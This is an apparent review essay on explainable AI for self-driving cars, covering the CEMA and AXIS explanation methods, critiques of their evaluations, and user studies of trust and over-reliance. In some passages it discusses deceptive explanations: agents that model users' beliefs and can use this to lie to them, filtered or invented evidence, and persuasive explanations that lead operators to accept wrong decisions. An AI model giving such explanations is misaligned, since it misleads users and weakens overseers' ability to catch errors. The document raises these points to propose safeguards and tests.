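Filtering causes by relevance can hide the one a passenger most needs to know about. Suppose the strongest cause of a lane change was that a van blocked the ego car's camera, with a weight of 3.9, and the braking of vehicle 1 came second with 3.6. Passengers rate the relevance of the blocked camera at only 0.1, because human drivers have no cameras and would not think of it. Its score falls to 0.39, so the passenger hears about the braking instead. That answer is true, relevant and easy to understand, but the passenger doesn't learn that the car's camera was blocked.

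A user model makes the problem worse if the system's designers care more about satisfied users than informed ones. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that an agent that can model people's beliefs can also use that ability to lie to them, and their book includes methods for doing so. They want designers to build systems that understand human values and emotions without exploiting them. They add that people may not realise that an apparently simple tool is modelling them, which is a reason to tell them.

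Model reconciliation partly guards against misleading explanations. Every correction must move the user's model towards the agent's actual model, so the system can't invent reasons to convince the user. But it may leave false beliefs uncorrected if they don't affect how the plan looks to the user, and a minimally complete explanation may even depend on them. The monotonic version is safer because the plan must still make sense if the user later learns the rest of the agent's model.

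One check for CEMA would be to measure how well the cited causes predict the decision across the simulated runs. If the full set of features predicts it correctly in 95 runs out of 100 and the cited causes do so in only 70, the filter has removed something important and the system should put it back. This check would not catch a cited feature that merely accompanies the real cause. A simpler rule would be to always keep the top-ranked cause, even if users rate it as irrelevant, and to use their ratings only to choose the causes that follow it.

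As a safeguard, Gyevnar proposes that the system track whether users trust it too much or too little, so that they know when not to rely on it. In the example of the blocked camera, a passenger who had heard only about the braking might give the car a high trust rating. If the system had data showing the blockage, it could respond to that rating by telling the passenger about the camera.

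## What changes when a language model asks the questions?

With CEMA, researchers had to turn the passenger's words into a query by hand, and the passenger had to keep asking until a useful cause came up. CEMA's successor, AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation), gives both jobs to a language model. The user asks one question in ordinary words, and the model runs its own experiments in a driving simulator for up to ten rounds, then writes the answer. Gyevnár and colleagues released a preprint about AXIS in 2025 and presented the final version at a conference in May 2026.

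### Four queries and a stopping rule

AXIS first describes the drive so far in text. The text can include the road layout, the position and speed of each vehicle the ego car can see, and each vehicle's manoeuvres with their start and end times. In one example from the preprint, a vehicle follows its lane from timestep 0 to 72 (at 20 timesteps per second), gives way from 73 to 120 and then stops.

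In each round, the language model has to reply with a single query:

| Query | What the model specifies | What the simulator does |
|---|---|---|
| add | A starting position and a goal | Adds a vehicle |
| remove | A vehicle | Runs the scene from the start without it |
| whatif | A vehicle, one or more manoeuvres and a time | Forces the vehicle to carry out the manoeuvres from that time |
| what | A vehicle and a time | Looks up what the vehicle was doing |

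For a what-if query, the simulator goes back or forward to the chosen time, forces the manoeuvre, and lets the other vehicles respond until the run ends. AXIS then describes in text the new run and the ego car's reward for each component, such as time to goal or steering. The model uses this text to write a provisional explanation, which remains available to it in later rounds.

When the model judges that it has enough information, it answers DONE instead of choosing a query, then writes a final explanation from all the information it has received. The average was about five rounds, although one model usually reached the limit of ten. AXIS has no separate check on whether the model was right to stop.

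Gyevnár and colleagues also measured which parts of the text made explanations more correct. The named manoeuvres helped both models they tested. The larger model made better use of positions and speeds, while the smaller one made better use of raw acceleration and steering. Models with up to 7 billion parameters failed at the whole task because they copied text from the description instead of proposing meaningful experiments.

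### One lane change, traced

The published example is the familiar lane change, with the ego car as vehicle 0 and a third car, vehicle 2, waiting at the junction. The user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes, and the language model makes four queries:

| Query | Result | The model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| what(1, 40) | Vehicle 1 was changing to the right lane | Vehicle 1 was merging into the ego car's lane |
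| remove(1) | The ego car stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40) | Both cars continue in the same lane | Staying in the lane was less safe and less efficient |
| what(2, 60) | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence on the decision |

The final explanation is that the ego car changed lanes because vehicle 1's earlier lane change blocked its path and slowed it down.

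Removing vehicle 1 directly tests whether it is a cause, a test that CEMA lacked. Forcing the ego car to stay in its lane measures the foil in the same traffic.

The conclusion about vehicle 2 has less support. The model only looked up what vehicle 2 was doing, and a car that is giving way can still affect a decision. The query remove(2) would have tested whether vehicle 2 did. The conclusion is right, but the model seems to have reached it from general knowledge of driving.

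Removing vehicle 1 takes away its cut-in, braking and right turn together, so the test cannot show which of them mattered. Gyevnár and colleagues published excerpts from five models' explanations of this scene, and only one mentions that vehicle 1 was going to slow down or turn. A further query that made vehicle 1 cut in and then continue straight would help separate these causes.

### Chosen experiments instead of random samples

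AXIS changes one thing and checks the result, whereas CEMA looks for patterns across random runs. If vehicle 2 brakes only because vehicle 1 does, the lane change will still happen when vehicle 2 is removed, so AXIS can rule out vehicle 2 as a cause without a regression. It also doesn't need a list of features or probabilities for what each driver might do, only a simulator that lets a program override a vehicle's behaviour.

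But each query runs the simulator only once, and one run can mislead if the agents act partly at random. In the worked example for CEMA, the ego car changed lanes in 15% of runs even when vehicle 1 did not brake, so a language model that tested this once might see a lane change and conclude that the braking was irrelevant. Running the test three times and taking the majority result would reduce the chance of a misleading result from 15% to about 6%.

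A language model also tests only the possibilities it generates. In one test scene, vehicle 1 slows down as if to let another car pass, then drives straight on and collides with the ego car. The models mostly ignored this odd behaviour. Gyevnár and colleagues found that the models never proposed an experiment in which a driver acts irrationally, apparently because they assumed everyone follows the rules. CEMA's smoothed predictions would at least include some unlikely driving.

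The models also did badly when a building or another car hid a vehicle from the ego car. They either missed the hidden vehicle or treated every vehicle except the ego car as hidden. The add query could have helped. If a visible car has stopped for no apparent reason, a model can use the query to put a car behind the building and check whether the visible car then stops in the simulation. But most of the models mainly used remove and what-if queries.

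The other big change is that the language model's summary replaces the numerical ranking. AXIS never calculates an effect size, although the 2026 paper describes it as based on the Counterfactual Effect Size Model. The language model selects which causes to treat as most important, and an engineer has no causal weights to inspect if the selection looks wrong.

In AXIS, the long exchange is between the language model and the simulator rather than between the model and the user. The published algorithm clears the record whenever the user asks a new question, so if a passenger followed up with "Any other reasons?", the language model would not have access to its earlier answer. Keeping the record between questions would presumably fix this.

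### Results with a language model as judge

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five scenarios involve ordinary driving, two involve an irrational driver and three involve a hidden vehicle. Each scenario has one to three questions, for a total of 22.

The experiments used five language models from around early 2025. In the baseline, each model explained the drive from the initial description, without a simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations. It rated each one's correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's description of the scene. It also rated whether the explanation seemed complete, satisfying, detailed enough and useful for deciding when to trust the car, and these ratings made up a preference score. It then used the explanation to predict the ego car's goal and next action, choosing from four options for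 each.

In the table below, the first number in each pair is the baseline and the second is AXIS:

| Model | Correctness | Preference | Goals predicted (of 22) | Actions predicted (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
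| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

Correctness rose for all five models, and goal prediction rose for four. Action prediction and preference each fell for three models. The conference version has the same scores as the preprint, and neither includes a study with people.

Many of these differences are small. Action prediction for o4-mini dropped by only one question. With no explanation, the judge predicted about 12 of the 22 goals and 12 of the actions, so DeepSeek-R1's explanations didn't help with either. Goal prediction may have improved simply because simulated runs continue until the scenario ends, which lets the language model include where the ego car is heading in its explanation. That may be useful to a passenger, but it doesn't show that the explanation has the right causes.

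### Was the comparison fair?

For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues say they selected the AXIS explanation with the highest combined score for preference and correctness across rounds, then reported its scores. The baseline had only one attempt, so the comparison favours AXIS even if the simulations are useless. If the judge gave every explanation a 2, 3 or 4 at random, a single attempt would average 3, but the best of five would average about 3.9, a larger rise than any in the table. The real effect would be smaller because explanations from successive rounds resemble one another.

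A passenger could not get the best round either, since choosing it requires the expert's description. The preprint's appendix makes a rough correction possible, because it gives average scores over all rounds for each scenario. Weighting these by the number of questions gives the following:

| Model | Baseline correctness | AXIS, reported | AXIS, average of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.22 |
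| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 3.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 3.17 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 3.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 3.66 |

On these averages, three models still improve, Llama stays about the same and DeepSeek-R1 gets slightly worse. The averages are somewhat unfair to AXIS because they include early rounds in which the model had run only one experiment. GPT-4.1's preference score averages about 2.7 over all rounds but is 2.50 in the supposedly best ones, with no gain in correctness to make up for it, so the selection may not have worked quite as described. Scoring only the final explanation, the one a user would receive, would avoid the problem.

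The same appendix shows that AXIS helps more often in scenarios with ordinary driving. Its average correctness is higher than the baseline's in 18 of 25 combinations of scenario and model there, but in only 9 of 25 for scenarios with irrational drivers or hidden vehicles.

Scores also varied from round to round. They dropped in the seventh, when Llama removed a vehicle it had not tested before and based its explanation on that result alone, and mostly recovered in the eighth. More experiments therefore don't guarantee a better explanation, and a system that stopped right after such a drop would give a worse one than it had a round earlier.

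The preference scores may depend more on how the judge scores than on how good the explanations are. Gyevnár and colleagues read the judge's reasons and found that it often gave low scores because an explanation lacked raw data, such as exact times or distances. People may not want such details. The instructions in the AXIS preprint also told the models to leave out raw data on states and actions, so the judge penalised them for following instructions. Llama was told to be as brief as possible, and its scores suffered most.

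The judge scoring correctness was also given an expert description that gets the first scenario wrong. It has the ego car moving left, but the car moves right to prepare for a right turn. An accurate explanation could therefore have lost marks. The error affects the baseline too, so it adds noise without clearly favouring either side.

### Does the explanation follow from the experiments?

Cars often change lanes when another car cuts in, and a language model can give that explanation without a simulator. The baseline explanations earned up to 3.73 out of 5 for correctness. A correct explanation from AXIS is therefore weak evidence that the model used the simulation results.

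One example suggests that the simulations can matter. Without them, GPT-4.1's explanation was that the ego car sped up because vehicle 1 had created space by moving right. With AXIS, it correctly identified vehicle 1 as being in the way. Gyevnár and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek-V3 used the remove and what-if queries less and had the lowest correctness score. But it also had the lowest score without the simulator, and its improvement with AXIS was the second largest of the five models.

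A better test would be to tamper with the results. Suppose the ego car stays in its lane when the simulator removes vehicle 1, but AXIS gives the language model a false result in which the ego car still changes lanes. An explanation based on the experiments should no longer cite vehicle 1 as a cause. If the explanation still cites it, the model is relying on prior assumptions.

Another useful test would let the baseline rewrite its answer for as many rounds as AXIS gets, but without a simulator. Any remaining advantage for AXIS would then have to come from the simulations, not the extra attempts. The papers report neither test.

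Checking individual answers is easier. According to DeepSeek-R1's explanation of the lane change, the ego car stayed in its lane both when vehicle 1's manoeuvre was prevented and when vehicle 1 was removed. A program could check the record for whether the model ran those tests and got those results. This would catch invented evidence, but not a poor choice of experiments.

AXIS could also have a program weigh the evidence. The language model would choose what to test, and the program would run each test 20 times and count the lane changes. If the ego car changed lanes in 18 runs with all the traffic present, in 3 without vehicle 1, and in 18 without vehicle 2, the program would let the model cite vehicle 1 but not vehicle 2. This would keep AXIS's flexible questions and restore something like CEMA's ranking.

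### Other uses of language models

A language model can also translate between a user and a separate system that works out the answer. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to mediate explanations of automated plans. The aim is to help human planners think through a plan and work out what they want from it, not to replace them. If an automated planner still does the calculation, as in the method of Krarup and colleagues, the language model can go wrong only by misreading the question or misreporting the result.

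Some systems use a language model to explain an agent's behaviour from recordings. The preprint by Gyevnár and colleagues cites SySLLM (2025), which summarises an agent's general habits from many recorded runs, though its developers tested it only in simple grid worlds. Such a summary would not explain a particular lane change. The preprint also cites Yang and colleagues (2025), who train language models to explain an agent's decisions instead of relying on prompts.

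All these systems explain another agent. Explaining an agent built on a language model is harder, because its reasons are not in a readable plan or a separate reward for each aim. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a 2026 summary of her doctoral research, Montese asks whether reliable explanations are always possible for such agents. She argues that language models learn to predict the next piece of text rather than to understand what language means, which makes it harder to trace a purpose from their inputs to their outputs.

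Montese's own method infers an agent's aims from its observed behaviour. It estimates how likely the agent is to fulfil a possible desire from its current situation. She is now comparing this estimate with the highest probability the agent could achieve. If an agent has a 20% chance of fulfilling a desire and could reach at most 25%, it is probably pursuing that desire under difficult conditions, whereas if it could reach 90%, it is probably pursuing something else. She has applied the basic method to self-driving cars. The method needs only a record of situations and actions, so it might also work for language-model agents if someone can describe their situations in a manageable number of categories.

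*Explainability in Traditional and Agentic AI Systems* (2026) instead explains language-model agents from their execution logs, which contain their tool calls, intermediate reasoning and changes of state. The logs can show where an agent changed strategy or recovered from an error. As with Ex-Plan, the explanation is based on recorded events, but the logs do not show what the agent would have done otherwise.

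Suppose an agent books a train instead of a flight after a search returns a flight fare of €300. The log shows that the agent saw the fare, and the agent may even have written that the flight was too expensive. To test whether the fare caused the choice, we could restart the agent from the same point with a fare of €80 and see whether it books the flight, repeating the test because its choices may vary. This is an AXIS what-if query with the agent in place of the simulated driver. The test is easy when the agent only reads a fare, but much harder when it has been exchanging emails with people, because we would also have to simulate their replies.

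## Do these explanations help the people who receive them?

A passenger might like CEMA's explanation of the lane change and trust the car more after hearing it, but still not know what the car would do if vehicle 1 sped up. Liking an explanation, trusting the agent, predicting its behavior and making better decisions are different outcomes, and an explanation can improve one without improving the others. Most of the agent studies below measured liking and trust, since a short questionnaire is enough for both.

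### Ratings of CEMA's explanations

Gyevnar and colleagues ran two online surveys in the US. In the first, 54 people watched short overhead animations of driving scenes and explained one car's behaviour in their own words. The researchers wanted these explanations as a baseline because they knew of no public method for explaining driving that would allow a meaningful comparison with CEMA. They collected 408 explanations of CEMA's four test scenes, discarded 26 that were vacuous or obviously wrong, and chose 25 good ones for each scene. They also released a larger collection covering 14 scenes as the HEADD dataset (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions).

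In the second survey, 200 people each watched two of the four scenes. For each scene, they rated ten explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they explained what the car did. The ten came from a pool of five by CEMA and 25 by people. Half the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew that the car had generated them. For someone with no experience of automated driving, the estimated averages are:

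| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's explanations labelled | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| No labels | 3.09 | 3.10 |

Explanations from the two sources score almost the same without labels. With labels, CEMA's score 0.16 higher (standard error 0.08). In their main text, Gyevnar and colleagues mistakenly report that CEMA was significantly ahead without labels, by 0.22 (standard error 0.08). According to the appendix, 0.22 is how much lower CEMA's explanations scored without the label than with it.

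They also report a p-value of 0.21 for the difference of 0.16, which is too high for an estimate twice the size of its standard error. That p-value comes from a test of the average difference between the two sources across the labelled and unlabelled conditions, which is only about 0.07.

CEMA's explanations thus did about as well as good explanations by ordinary people. However, the researchers chose the human explanations to cover several types, including some that described the car's actions without giving a reason. Such a description may be clear and still be a poor explanation. Ratings also varied far more between individual explanations than between CEMA's and people's. In the lane-change scene, the average ratings of the 30 explanations ranged from 1.80 to 4.11.

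Participants rated CEMA's explanations higher when they were labelled as coming from the car, perhaps because they expected the car to know its own reasons. A real passenger would always know that the explanations came from the car, so the labelled condition is more realistic, but its higher score doesn't mean that the explanations were better.

Participants in the two surveys rated finished sentences and did not ask CEMA any questions, so the surveys did not test whether follow-up questions make explanations more relevant or easier to understand.

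### Did CEMA raise trust?

The 200 participants also rated nine statements about self-driving cars, such as "I feel safe relying on a self-driving car", on a five-point scale. One group of 101 did so before seeing any explanations, and the other 99 did so afterwards. The second group's ratings averaged 0.11 points higher (standard error 0.05).

Even this small difference is uncertain. The statistical model has no term for the participant, so one person's nine answers count as if nine different people had given them. People who feel safe in self-driving cars probably also find them reliable, so the nine answers contain less information than nine independent ones would. If the answers had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.095, and a difference of 0.11 would no longer be significant.

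The design also can't credit CEMA with the increase. Everyone in the second group had read a mixture of CEMA's explanations and human ones, and no group read only human explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues still suggest that CEMA may be better at building trust than explanations by non-experts, because participants who rated CEMA's explanations higher also trusted self-driving cars more. Among people who gave the human explanations an average of 3, each extra point for CEMA's went with about 0.23 points more trust, while ratings of the human explanations made practically no difference. (The coefficient they print is 0.35, with a standard error of 0.15, but it strictly applies to someone who rated the human explanations at zero, which the scale did not allow.)

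But about half of these participants answered the trust questions before reading any explanation, so for them the explanations can't have caused the trust. People who already trust self-driving cars may be more willing to accept the reasons such a car gives.

### Aims, mechanisms and hypotheticals

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (published at a conference in 2025) uses the full HEADD dataset to find out which kinds of explanation people prefer. The 54 writers had responded to four prompts about each scene they watched:

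- Descriptive: describe the car's actions.
- Teleological: explain why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal".
- Mechanistic: explain how the car was influenced to take these actions.
- Counterfactual: describe changes to the scenario that would make the car act differently.

Another 382 people each watched one scene and rated 13 of the 986 explanations left after excluding responses to the descriptive prompt. Each explanation received five to seven ratings. The researchers measured quality by averaging ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed an explanation seemed.

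Responses to the mechanistic and teleological prompts scored slightly higher for quality than responses to the counterfactual prompt, by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) respectively. The best predictor of quality, whichever prompt was used, was how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. It made no difference whether the writer had been explaining a "self-driving car" or a "car".

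The study gives some reason not to answer a why-question with a hypothetical, but no reason to avoid contrasts. The survey used the word "contrastive" for counterfactual explanations, but its counterfactual prompt was about what would have changed the car's behaviour, not the difference between a fact and a foil. One typical response was that without the pedestrians the car could have sped up immediately, which is the kind of answer CEMA gives to what-if questions. The teleological prompt was closer to a contrastive question, because it was about why the car did one thing over another, and its responses did well.

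The comparison also put the counterfactual responses at a disadvantage, because their writers had to describe changes to the scene, but raters judged the results as explanations of why the car behaved as it did.

The findings support CEMA's practice of giving the aim first, but suggest that passengers should not have to ask separately for the mechanism. Raters judged that 73% of the explanations combined at least two modes, for example by mentioning both the pedestrians and the aim of letting them cross.

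Longer explanations and those that cited more causes also received higher ratings. This counts against the view that people want only one or two causes, but it may be partly due to how the study measured quality. Two of the three questions behind the score are about whether an explanation is complete and detailed enough, which favors longer explanations. Writers who took more care probably also wrote more, so their care may explain some of the difference in ratings.

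### Contrastive, full or no explanation

Winikoff tested contrastive explanations more directly. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group received full explanations of what the system did, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none. At the end, all three groups saw both kinds of explanation for each situation and said which they preferred. After exclusions, 104 people remained. Their median trust in each system, on a five-point scale, was:

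| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the two figures for full explanations are the other way round, but this does not affect the order.)

People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = 0.009 and p = 0.04), but trust with either kind did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation. The difference may therefore come from contrastive explanations raising trust or from full explanations lowering it. There is some evidence that full explanations lowered it, since in two of the six situations, people who received them were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. They may also have given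 people more to disagree with.

Despite the higher trust, participants preferred contrastive explanations in only two of the six situations. They preferred full explanations in two others and had no significant preference in the remaining two. The groups gave similar ratings for the quality of the explanations and for whether the level of detail was right. People with contrastive explanations thought they understood the system better in only one situation (p = 0.04), which could easily be chance given six tests.

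The exclusions are a further reason for caution. Winikoff dropped 30 people who failed an attention check, which is standard practice, and then another 27 whose answers to a short and a longer trust questionnaire differed too much. The second step removed a fifth of the attentive participants based on their answers about trust, which the study was measuring. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have trusted the robot in two situations and been put off by the third. An analysis that included them would show whether the result depends on excluding them.

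Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, had earlier tested contrastive explanations with 90 volunteers who watched a simulation of delivery drones controlled by belief-desire-intention agents. They divided the volunteers into three groups of 30:

- The first received ordinary explanations through a fixed filter.
- The second received ordinary explanations through a filter that adapted to how complex the situation was.
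- The third had the adaptive filter and also received contrastive explanations when something unexpected happened, such as a package being damaged.

On four questions about how well they understood the simulation, the third group scored 1.0 to 1.4 points higher than the first on a five-point scale, but this difference combines the effects of the adaptive filter and the contrastive explanations. The second group differed from the third only in not receiving contrastive explanations. The third group scored about 0.5 points higher than the second on each question, and none of these differences was significant. With 30 people per group, a difference had to be at least 0.6 points to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The third group also found the simulation slightly less predictable than the second did (by 0.47 points, p = 0.057).

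All these results are based on people's opinions of their own understanding. Winikoff cites a study of autonomous vehicle explanations by Omeiza and colleagues that also tested a skill. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary why-explanations, but they made people significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

### Conversations and decisions

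*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) tested whether people benefit from being able to ask questions. The study compared a conversational interface with a dashboard for explaining an AI system's advice to people who make the final decision. Users of the conversational interface understood the system better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the system too much and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. This over-reliance got worse when the researchers used language-model agents to improve the conversations.

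He and Aishwarya think the likely cause is an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe we understand something better than we do. A conversation could strengthen the illusion, because a fluent reply to each question makes it feel as if nothing is left to explain. This is a concern for CEMA's interaction loop, and more so for AXIS, where a language model writes the answers. A passenger who gets sensible replies to three questions about a lane change may stop wondering whether the car has misjudged the traffic.

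The comparison with driving has limits. A passenger may not be able to overrule the car, so trusting it too much might not affect a particular trip. Over-reliance matters more for a safety driver or for an operator who can stop a drone.

Buçinca and colleagues were concerned that people who rely on AI for decisions may lose skill, even when the AI explains itself. They built explanations around the choice a person would probably have made, and these helped people decide better on their own. So contrastive explanations may reduce the loss of skill if they address what the person is likely to get wrong.

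Measuring independent decisions was a good choice because it can distinguish learning from copying. Someone who blindly copies a good AI will be accurate as long as the AI is there, even if they have learned nothing. The study of selective explanations mentioned earlier also found promising signs of less over-reliance, so explanations fitted to the user don't have to make people more credulous.

But these three studies concern decision aids, not agents that act by themselves. To adapt Buçinca and colleagues' method to a self-driving car, experimenters could ask the passenger what they would have done. The system could then use that answer as the foil, explain why the car acted differently, and test whether the passenger makes better predictions in the next scene.

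### Can ratings stand in for performance?

Researchers have good reasons to ask people to rate explanations. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* criticises researchers who judge explanations only by fidelity (how closely an explanation matches the algorithm), because people differ in what they understand and in which causes they value. A faithful explanation is useless to a passenger if nobody can follow it, and ratings can detect this problem. Ratings are also quick to collect, as the typical participant in CEMA's second survey finished in under ten minutes.

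A higher rating may not mean that someone has learned more. The same paper acknowledges that subjective ratings can diverge from objective measures, such as how well people predict a system's behaviour, and that whether teleological explanations help with prediction is still an open question. It cites a 2020 paper by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*.

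In earlier experiments, people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than mechanistic ones and predicted a system better after receiving them. In one, Celar and Byrne (2023) used a simple program that decided whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. A counterfactual explanation might be that the person would have been under the limit after three drinks. In HEADD, counterfactual responses received the lowest ratings, possibly because people think of a self-driving car as having goals and want to hear about them. But nobody tested whether those responses helped people predict the car. They might have, since "if there were no pedestrians, the car would have sped up" directly describes what the car does in another situation.

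Researchers can fairly easily test whether explanations help people predict what an agent will do. In a 2020 study of action influence models, Madumal and colleagues had 120 people watch agents play the strategy game *StarCraft II* and predict their actions. Participants who received causal explanations predicted better than those who received simpler ones. The study also measured satisfaction and trust. In the evaluation of AXIS, a language model made the predictions instead, so the results don't show how well people would predict with the same explanations.

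For the lane change, a test could show participants an explanation and then a new scene in which vehicle 1 cuts in but keeps its speed. Participants who have learned that vehicle 1's braking mattered should predict that the car will stay in its lane, while those who have learned only that cars change lanes to save time might predict either outcome. The test would also reveal whether a contrastive explanation leaves out too much. If the explanation covers only why the car didn't go straight, participants may still predict poorly whether it will brake.

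Prediction can be a misleading proxy too. A safety driver may correctly predict that the car will pull out but not notice that this is dangerous. If an explanation is meant to help someone decide when to intervene, participants in the study have to make that decision, and some of the agent's choices have to be wrong.

Suppose an operator reviews 100 decisions by a drone, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and can accept or block each one:

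| Explanation | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Accepted overall | Correct calls by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Persuasive | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Informative | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 92 |

The persuasive explanations make the operator accept everything, so researchers who measured only trust would see a large improvement and choose them over the informative ones. But the operator makes no more correct calls than before, and now lets through all 20 errors instead of ten. The informative explanations prevent 16 of the errors while leaving the overall level of trust unchanged.

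Some of the trust questions in CEMA's survey have this problem. One statement was that self-driving cars are reliable and that "I can count on them to be correct at all times". No car is correct at all times, so a participant who agreed more strongly after reading the explanations would have become less accurate. Agreement barely changed, from 2.30 to 2.32. The statements were also about self-driving cars in general, and a sensible explanation from one car is weak evidence about the rest. The HEADD survey had a better question, about whether an explanation helped the rater judge when to trust the car and when not to. Teleological responses had an advantage of only 0.04 over counterfactual ones on that question (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.09), and raters were still judging their own ability.

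More trust is good only if the agent deserves it. Winikoff describes the robot and the drone as trustworthy, so higher trust in them was appropriate. CEMA's four scenes likewise show decisions that the planner's designers considered rational. Neither study could therefore show whether an explanation can make a bad decision sound reasonable. Researchers could test this by adding a scene in which the planner wrongly infers that an oncoming car will stop, having the system explain its decision to pull out, and recording how many people would brake.
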